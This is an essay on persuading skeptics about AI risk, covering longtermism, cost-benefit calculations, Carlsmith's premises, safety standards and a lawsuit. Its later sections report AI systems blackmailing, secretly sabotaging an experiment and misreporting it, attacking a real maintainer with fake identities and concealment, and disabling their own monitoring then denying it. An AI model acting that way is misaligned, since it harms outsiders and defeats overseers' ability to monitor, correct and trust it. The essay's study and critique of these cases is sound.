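William MacAskill, the philosopher who did most to popularise longtermism, replied in a comment on Alexander's post. He conceded that a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he called this agreement between longtermist and short-term priorities fragile, because new evidence or more funding could end it. He wanted advocates to promote their goals rather than the means that currently serve them. For example, if animal advocates persuade people to eat less meat for their health, those people may replace beef with chicken, which would harm more animals because it takes many more chickens to supply the same amount of meat.

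MacAskill feared that people who joined because AI might kill them would leave if AI progress slowed. He also feared they might decide that AI's benefits to them, perhaps even an endless and blissful life, were worth a small risk, and then try to speed it up. Nanda replied that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the argument about AI anyway, so arguing for longtermism first only adds another claim to accept. He also thought that very few people accept the danger and then turn to something else because they don't care about future generations. Neither had data on who stays. Progress did not slow, so nobody knows whether such recruits would have left.

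The second fear looks better founded since Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked out what follows if only existing people count. His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

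(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom's fuller models allow for safety research and often favour a delay, though usually of less than ten years. An advocate of a long ban who tells a listener to think only of people alive now may therefore be helping the other side. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

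The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumption that people would live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%. The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second. An advocate can point out that ordinary morality forbids some ways of gambling with other people's lives, whatever the expected total of years lived.

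Other readers of Alexander's post objected that the claim about AI is itself the hard part of the argument. One called the arguments for a high probability brittle, and said that his own estimate came from years of work that he could not condense into a few paragraphs. Another, who often talked with newcomers, found that they took longtermism seriously more easily than the idea that AI might kill them. Longtermism also makes the case less dependent on a high estimate of the risk. If trillions of future lives count, a 0.1% risk over 30 years is still among the most important problems in the world. Without them, the case depends on whether the risk is a few per cent or a small fraction of 1%.

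This objection matters for the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who do not accept Nanda's 1%. Their median estimate was 0.12% by 2100. Dropping the philosophy removes a premise that many listeners reject, but it makes the case depend more on the probability, which these skeptics also reject. So it matters how low the probability can go before the case fails.

### A cost-benefit calculation

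Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply that method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think the longtermist argument is of little use to a democratic government, partly because it would justify too much. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for a minuscule reduction in the risk, and voters would vote it out.

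The method starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay for safety and the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million as its current official figure.

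Suppose a programme lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%.

340,000,000 × 0.001 = 340,000 expected lives

340,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

This comes to $14,200 per American, and it counts no foreigners and no future generations.

Shulman and Thornley's own calculation is more cautious. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so they give each American a 5/9 chance of dying in it. They value a life at only $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year, as if all of it arrived at the end of ten years. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is still worth $646 billion, and they estimate that all their proposed measures would cost less than $400 billion.

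A skeptic may put the risk of the catastrophe at 0.01% instead of 1%, which is 100 times lower. That gap is realistic, since the two groups in 2023 ended up further apart. The programme can then no longer cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, because the whole risk is only 0.01 points. If it still removes a tenth of the risk, its benefit is 100 times smaller.

| | Advocate | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
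| Risk before the programme | 1% | 0.01% |
| Cut in risk (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expected American lives saved | 340,000 | 3,400 |
| Value at $14.2 million a life | $4.8 trillion | $48 billion |
| Value per American | $14,200 | $142 |
| Value if discounted at 7% for ten years | $2.5 trillion | $25 billion |

On the skeptic's figures, a $400 billion programme would be very poor value, but a $10 billion programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth funding. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. Most of their budget is for pandemics, and someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can still accept that viruses are. They also defend the pandemic spending without forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage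 points is worth $32 billion a year.

The argument's weak point is its estimate of how much risk the spending would remove. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds like ours in 2025 and judge whether the proposed measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think the true figure is closer to five in a thousand. These are judgements about the whole list of measures, and nobody has measured what $10 billion of AI safety work would achieve.

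If spending is assumed to be less effective, the best amount for a skeptic to spend can fall to zero. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, also ignores future generations, and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. But in his central case, spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the avoidable risk. His rough formula for the best share of GDP to spend is willingness to pay minus a penalty for ineffective spending. With a 1% risk, this gives 60% minus 20%, or 40%, though the exact solution is 15.8%. With a 0.01% risk, willingness to pay falls to 0.6% while the penalty stays at 20%, so the best amount to spend is nothing. An advocate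 facing this skeptic needs evidence that a particular measure works, and may get further with that than by arguing about the probability.

Private donors should also apply a tougher test than governments, because they can give to the best charity anywhere. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) took a 10% risk from AI this century and assumed that spending $3 billion over 30 years would remove a hundredth of that risk. This would save 8 million lives in expectation at $375 each, compared with about $4,500 per life saved by malaria nets. Lifland called the numbers rough, and several readers thought the AI estimate was too favorable. If the risk is 100 times lower, the cost per life rises to $37,500. Malaria nets are then about eight times better value, but AI safety still costs far less per life than the $14.2 million at which American regulators value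 one. A skeptic who accepts the lower risk could therefore consistently want the government to fund AI safety and give their own money to a malaria charity.

### What the ordinary case leaves out

If only present people count, a pandemic that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, but longtermists think extinction is far worse because survivors could rebuild. Refuges in which a small group could outlast a catastrophe would save few of the people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should also count what citizens would pay out of moral concern for the future. They think $5 a year per American, or $1.65 billion a year in total, would buy extensive refuges.

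The present-day case also gives work on nuclear war more weight relative to work on AI than longtermism does, because a nuclear war could kill billions but leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. It barely addresses a future in which everyone survives but AI permanently locks in bad values. MacAskill thinks such futures account for much of what humanity stands to lose.

Many people who would never call themselves longtermists still care somewhat about the long-term future. When Lifland pressed him, Alexander said that his own longtermism amounted to a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when respondents were prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they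 were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. So an advocate can start with the people alive now and then add, in a sentence or two, that extinction would also prevent everything that might have come after them.

Lifland thinks honesty requires advocates to mention the far future too if it is a large part of why they care. This duty seems clearest when they are talking to someone deciding whether to spend a career on AI safety, who might choose differently if only present lives counted. Lifland is less sure that it applies to donors, and even less sure about policymakers.

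## Building an argument on premises the listener accepts

An advocate who leaves out the far future still has to show that AI is dangerous, and the standard argument for that takes many steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets it out as six premises and assigns a probability to each, so a listener can see which premise they doubt.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote about AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly well what they could do with more power, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. He expects such systems to have a reason to seek power whatever their goals are, because power helps with most goals. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but an AI with bad goals might also try to stop the people cleaning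 up after it.

Two years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to a group of superforecasters. Carlsmith published their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each estimate in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
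|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
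| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounds his total to 5%, and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. He calls the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, a figure he repeats in his *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

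A skeptic who finds no fatal flaw in this argument can still doubt its conclusion by doubting each premise a little. Taking ten percentage points off each of Carlsmith's estimates cuts the overall probability from 5.1% to 1.6%. Even someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises, given the ones before it, should be only 53% sure of all six together.

The superforecasters found the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and their answers imply a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, not far below his 13.5%. Nearly all of their disagreement with him is about what happens after that. An advocate doesn't need to persuade such a person that AI will be powerful and hard to align, since they already think so. Some of the remaining disagreement isn't about forecasting, because whether it would be a catastrophe for AI to take over from humans is, as Carlsmith points out, largely a moral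 question.

### What the multiplication can miss

When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the overall probability, their median was 1%, five times what their separate answers imply. Some of that gap may arise because multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. But the gap also fits what Yudkowsky has for years called the "multiple-stage fallacy". *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a philosophy blogger, lists the three mistakes he had in mind. When people judge the later stages, they don't adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier ones happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anything looks unlikely once it is divided into enough stages.

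Failing to update can matter a great deal. Suppose you think AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, each of three stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Today each stage on its own has a 50% chance of going wrong, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. But if the first stage goes wrong, AI is probably hard to control, so the next stage will probably go wrong too. The right answer is:

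0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The blogger's own estimates show how much other routes can add to the risk. He multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone, and he also gave an 8% chance to catastrophe from people misusing AI. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.974 × 0.92, or about 10.4%. Carlsmith also leaves out misuse, and he calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds even for power-seeking AI. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's six conditions, which must all hold for catastrophe, with Soares's view that any one of several conditions is enough.

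The blogger reasonably replied that he had taken the earlier stages into account, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply, which is one reason a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. Multiplying can also exaggerate a risk if the stages are those needed for survival, as they were for several concerned participants in 2023.

Using fewer premises doesn't remove a skeptic's doubts. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses a version with only two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. This version is easy to remember, but the second premise now contains all of a skeptic's doubts about alignment, damage and recovery. It seems better to estimate the overall probability both directly and by stages, and to look for the reason if the answers differ.

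### Inferential distance

Some listeners can't see why anyone would believe a premise, so they don't consider it seriously enough to doubt it. Inferential distance is the number of steps between what a listener already knows and what a speaker takes for granted.

Carlsmith's premise about building safe systems is a good example. Someone who thinks programmers write an AI's goals into its code will wonder why they don't just leave out the desire for power. To follow Carlsmith, this person has to learn that developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour, that the system may behave well for reasons its developers didn't intend, that power is useful for many goals, and that no set of tests covers every situation. A speaker who learned all this years ago can easily skip explaining it. The listener then hears a startling, unsupported conclusion and may reasonably stop listening.

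When a listener doesn't know some steps of an argument, the advocate can teach those steps or find an argument that doesn't need them. Either approach may fail with someone who knows the steps and rejects them, as the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did. An advocate who isn't sure whether a listener knows the steps can ask them to explain the argument back.

### The safety-standards argument

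One argument that needs much less teaching goes like this:

1. Industries whose products could kill many people have to show that those products are acceptably safe before deploying them.
2. Advanced AI is such an industry.
3. So AI developers should have to show that their systems are acceptably safe before deploying them.

It doesn't mention superintelligence, and it doesn't depend on what goals an AI has.

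The claim about other industries is largely true. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and developers must demonstrate safety. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), designers of American nuclear reactors must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) gives the rule for civil aircraft that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. None of these rules requires zero risk. But a skeptic can point out that these industries are among the most tightly regulated, and that companies have sold most software without asking anyone's permission.

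So a lot depends on whether AI is more like aircraft or software. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) classes the most capable general-purpose models as dangerous technologies, because their abilities can be a threat whatever use the developer intended. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI is more like electricity, and that its dangers depend on how people use it. The comparison with aircraft is also hard to apply in practice, because a general-purpose model has countless uses and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could fail. In contrast, everyone agrees on what a plane crash is, and a drug trial measures particular effects in particular patients.

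*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* accepts that the techniques for meeting other industries' standards don't yet exist for AI, and concludes that the strictest standards should apply until they do. It compares AI with an unknown virus, which researchers handle in the most secure laboratories until they know how deadly it is. A skeptic can reply that viruses have a long record of killing people, so caution about a new one rests on experience. This reply is good against someone who has only the analogy, but much weaker against someone who can show what AI systems have already done.

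Safety is also harder to show for AI than for aircraft, because an AI system might behave better when an inspector is watching. A rule about deployment could also miss dangers that arise earlier. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from environments inside OpenAI, so a check on products before sale might not have stopped them. An advocate who cites that incident needs to argue for rules on training and internal use as well, which are closer to the rules for a virus laboratory than to those for a medicine.

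### Who has to prove what

Skeptics often say that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must first prove it dangerous. The safety-standards argument puts the burden of proof on developers instead. The best reason for this is that developers know most about their systems, have the means to test them, and make the profit, while other people bear much of the risk. The best reason against it is that developers can't prove a system free of a danger nobody can define, so the rule might block useful products indefinitely. Carlsmith himself thinks that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power in a way that plausibly did more harm than good. An advocate should therefore either be able to name the tests a developer could pass or say openly that the proposal is in effect a ban.

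Shifting the burden of proof makes a low estimate of the risk less decisive. The median skeptic in 2023 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% by 2100, or about 1 in 64,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is well below the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core. But such damage need not kill anyone, and a sensible regulator would set a far stricter limit for the end of civilisation. A skeptic's own estimate might exceed that limit. The comparison is rough, because engineers can analyse a reactor's parts, while the skeptics were giving their best guess.

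The physicist Max Tegmark told Canadian members of parliament that companies should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, according to openparliament.ca. He would begin with child safety, which he said about 95% of American Republicans and Democrats support. Once lawmakers are used to treating AI "like any other industry", they could add standards against helping terrorists make bioweapons. This order is sensible if the aim is to pass laws, but a law that protects children from chatbots isn't by itself evidence that AI could escape human control.

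### Arguing without an agreed probability

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests another way to avoid a fight over numbers. Lohn argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, based on those three sides. But you know only that at least one of the six sides has a star and at least two don't.

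Lohn divides a person's view into three parts that add up to one: evidence for an outcome (C), evidence against it (N), and ignorance (I). Two measures follow, and he shows how to get a probability from the same parts:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

Probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn invented the last two rows of the table, but they match the 0.1% and 25% estimates the two groups gave in 2023.

| | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
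|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a star | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Skeptic on AI catastrophe | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned person on AI catastrophe | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

These two people's probabilities differ by a factor of 250, yet they see the same amount of evidence for catastrophe and disagree about how much evidence there is against it. Nobody asked the real participants about this, so nobody knows whether they disagreed in the same way. Lohn wants policymakers who ask an expert for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An advocate can ask a skeptic the same questions. The answers can show whether a skeptic who says 0.1% has good reasons to expect safety, which the advocate needs to address, or has seen nothing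 alarming and needs evidence.

The method has serious limits, some of which Lohn admits. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if they are undecided about the rest, but one standard rule gives 4% if they assign the rest to no catastrophe. People also have less practice estimating Belief than probability. Lohn thinks high Plausibility might motivate stronger policy, but Plausibility is high for almost anything that nobody has studied. A skeptic can fairly object that a lack of evidence against a disaster isn't a reason to spend money on it.

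For funding decisions, it may be more useful to ask how high the risk would have to be to justify a measure's cost. Without discounting, the $10 billion programme from the earlier cost-benefit calculation breaks even at a risk of about 0.002%, so people who put the risk above that can support it without settling on a number.

### The California lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits took a version of the safety argument to court in San Francisco. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and asked a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on an existing California statute against unfair business practices. It argues that the companies'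 conduct creates a public nuisance, which means harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs list five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

The complaint opens with the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents before turning to catastrophe. Even there, the plaintiffs rely more on the defendants' own words than on theory. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026)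 quotes their version of the safety-standards argument, which begins "No other industry is allowed" and condemns treating unsafe products as inevitable.

Using the companies' own warnings is clever, because the companies can't easily call them absurd. But it won't persuade a skeptic who thinks the warnings were marketing. If they were, the companies may have misled people, but the warnings aren't evidence of danger. The remedy the plaintiffs want, a halt to all new frontier models, is also much larger than the proven harm. A hacked website might justify damages or better security, but to justify a halt the plaintiffs need a claim about the future, and for that they have to rely on the abstract argument again. By 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

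Other plaintiffs have begun with harms that are easier to prove. Claims Journal reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. A judge could accept all the allegations about teenagers and still see no connection with self-improving AI.

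### A worked rewrite

Suppose the listener is like the superforecasters, who think AI could do enormous damage but don't expect humanity to lose control for good. Carlsmith's argument, in plain words, runs roughly as follows:

> Within a few decades, companies will probably be able to build AI agents that outdo people at tasks that bring power, and they will have strong reasons to build them. Agents that don't seek power may be much harder to make than agents that do. Some power-seeking agents could do terrible damage, which could grow until humanity permanently loses control. The chance of this by 2070 is more than 10%.

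An advocate could say this instead:

> Before a company can sell a new aircraft or medicine, it has to show that the product is acceptably safe, because a failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk. AI companies are building agents that act on their own, and in July 2026 one company's agents hacked another company. The people who run these companies say later systems could do far worse. Before an AI company trains or uses a more capable system, it should have to show independent inspectors that it can contain the system and shut it down.

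The second version is easier to accept partly because it claims less.

| Carlsmith's claim | What replaces it | What the rewrite no longer proves |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents will outdo people at tasks that bring power | Agents have already hacked a company | That AI will ever outdo people in general |
| Agents with many different goals have reason to seek power | Agents have done harm that nobody asked for | That they will seek power |
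| The damage could grow until humanity loses control | A failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk | That extinction or a permanent loss of control is possible |
| The chance is more than 10% by 2070 | Developers have to show that the risk is acceptable | Any probability or date |

The rewrite supports inspections, but not a permanent ban or emergency spending. It also needs premises that Carlsmith's argument doesn't, for example, that inspectors would be competent and that tests could distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. The second premise is weak, because a system that behaves well only while inspectors are watching would pass. To explain why inspectors should prepare for such a system, the advocate has to return to Carlsmith's argument that an AI might have a reason to hide what it wants.

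## Using evidence of what AI systems have done

Carlsmith argued from theory that an AI might have a reason to hide its goals. By the autumn of 2026, an advocate could also point to AI agents that had hidden what they did. To argue from such a case to future systems, the advocate has to explain what the system did, under what conditions, and what else would have to be true for the same behaviour to end in catastrophe. Skeptics mostly object to the last two points, which are tempting to leave out because what the system did usually makes a good story by itself.

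The conditions matter because they determine how much anyone should learn from the case. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if catastrophe is coming) / P(observation if it isn't)

Suppose an incident is twice as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in a world where it won't. The median skeptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, who ended at 0.12%, should then move to 0.24%, and the median concerned participant should move from 20% to 33%. Both updates are correct, even though the skeptic would still look unpersuaded. If almost any model, dangerous or not, would misbehave in a particular test, then misbehavior is about equally likely in both worlds and should move neither participant.

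### From constructed tests to unplanned incidents

The table ranks evidence by how closely the conditions resemble ordinary use, starting with the least realistic.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Why a skeptic may discount it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tell a model to misbehave | A model gives wrong answers when told to | It followed instructions |
| Researchers write a story that tempts a model | Anthropic's blackmail tests, 2025 | The story leaves few other ways to reach the goal |
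| Researchers vary the conditions across many simulated tasks | The UK AI Security Institute's replays, October 2026 | The model may suspect a simulation |
| An agent acts against real people during a test | The institute's incident, July 2026 | Testers had removed the usual safeguards |
| An agent misbehaves during routine work | OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring, October 2026 | Outsiders can't repeat it or see how often agents behave well |

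Constructed tests are less realistic than actual incidents, but they can be better science. Researchers can run a test hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, whereas an incident happens once and the company involved largely decides what to publish.

The main weakness of the evidence that advocates had before 2026 was its lack of realism. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none that gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. They had only two studies of AI copying itself without permission, which was part of the finding that skeptics in 2023 said would move them most, and the two pointed in opposite directions.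 Uuk and colleagues add, fairly, that nobody can responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, but this still leaves a gap in the evidence.

### The blackmail tests and their successors

In 2025 Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" tests placed AI models from several companies in fictional jobs. In the best-known scenario, a model facing shutdown learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and used this to blackmail the employee. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress against such behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

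In one of their new tests, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company, and the project lead has overruled its objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it made sure the training job would leave out the change the team wanted, then reported a routine success. It admitted the interference only when the project lead asked direct questions. The other 11 models acted secretly in one of 220 runs, although many of them interfered openly.

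Lynch and colleagues call these results early warning signs, not real-world incidents. They aimed to find "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". They searched for failures and revised this scenario while trying it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't show which company's model is safest. Even a model with no secret sabotage in 20 runs could still do it about 16% of the time, by the usual 95% interval. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be an evaluation.

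Another of their tests shows why an advocate should say whose goal a model was serving. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder mislead investors and remove a suspicious payment from a file. Because the model did what a dishonest user asked, the test is evidence about misuse and gives little support to the claim that AI will pursue goals of its own.

### The UK incident of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set out to measure hacking skill, not to study deception. According to its *Incident Report*, it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran the exercise 122 times. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its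 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can propose changes to the software. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who reviews changes, into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

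AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the fault explains only part of what happened.

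According to AISI, the agent did all this to complete its task, and deception was a by-product. AISI asked for "caution and nuance" because it had seen only a few events, under unusual conditions. It also wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic first responded that the incident showed a need to discuss how to test capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The company considered this behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

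### What the replays added

Mythos 5 had written during the incident that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that was a reasonable inference, the incident shows little more than a misunderstanding. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the run in a simulation, starting just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

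With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet with all 16 additions, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25. Several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed the same gap between answers and behaviour, though for some the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

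Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, sometimes treated dates in 2026 as evidence that the world was fake, although it was 2026. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They did not have the companies' training data, so this remains a hypothesis.

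To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, they ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5's 60%, then fell to 1% or less for three later models.

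An advocate might quote only the 60% figure, and a skeptic could reply that the drop shows developers found a fault and fixed it, as Barnett and colleagues predicted they would. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their alignment, so nobody can tell how much of the drop reflects better behaviour. OpenAI's high figure is also uncertain, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet.

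### OpenAI's disclosures

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its own agents. By 16 October it had reported 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two more recent cases, which the company disclosed four days later. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

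These two cases may be the most useful to an advocate because the instructions were routine and the damage was to the oversight that people would rely on if a more capable agent misbehaved. But OpenAI chose and described them, and a list of failures doesn't show how many jobs went well. AISI's ten bad runs are more informative in this respect because the other 112 are also on record. AISI has also been looking for similar behaviour in its older tests, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

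### The criticism from ape-language research

The best-known criticism of this kind of evidence is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which twelve researchers at AISI published a year before AISI's own incident. It compares research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers were delighted when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

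Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research has repeated several of these mistakes. Its famous stories are often anecdotes that lose important details when retold. In one, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him, saying it wasn't a robot, but a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing. Many studies also lack a proper comparison. In a paper on models hiding their abilities, for example, the model underperformed because it was instructed to, so the result may show only that models follow instructions.

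The critics object that the blackmail test was designed to rule out other ways for the model to meet its goal and to put it under strong pressure. They argue that a model given two conflicting instructions seems sinister when one of them is to shut down, but that the same conflict over which dessert to recommend wouldn't be seen as an existential risk. They also object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", since a model can play many roles, just as an actor can play a gangster without being one. They don't deny that AI might scheme, and they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

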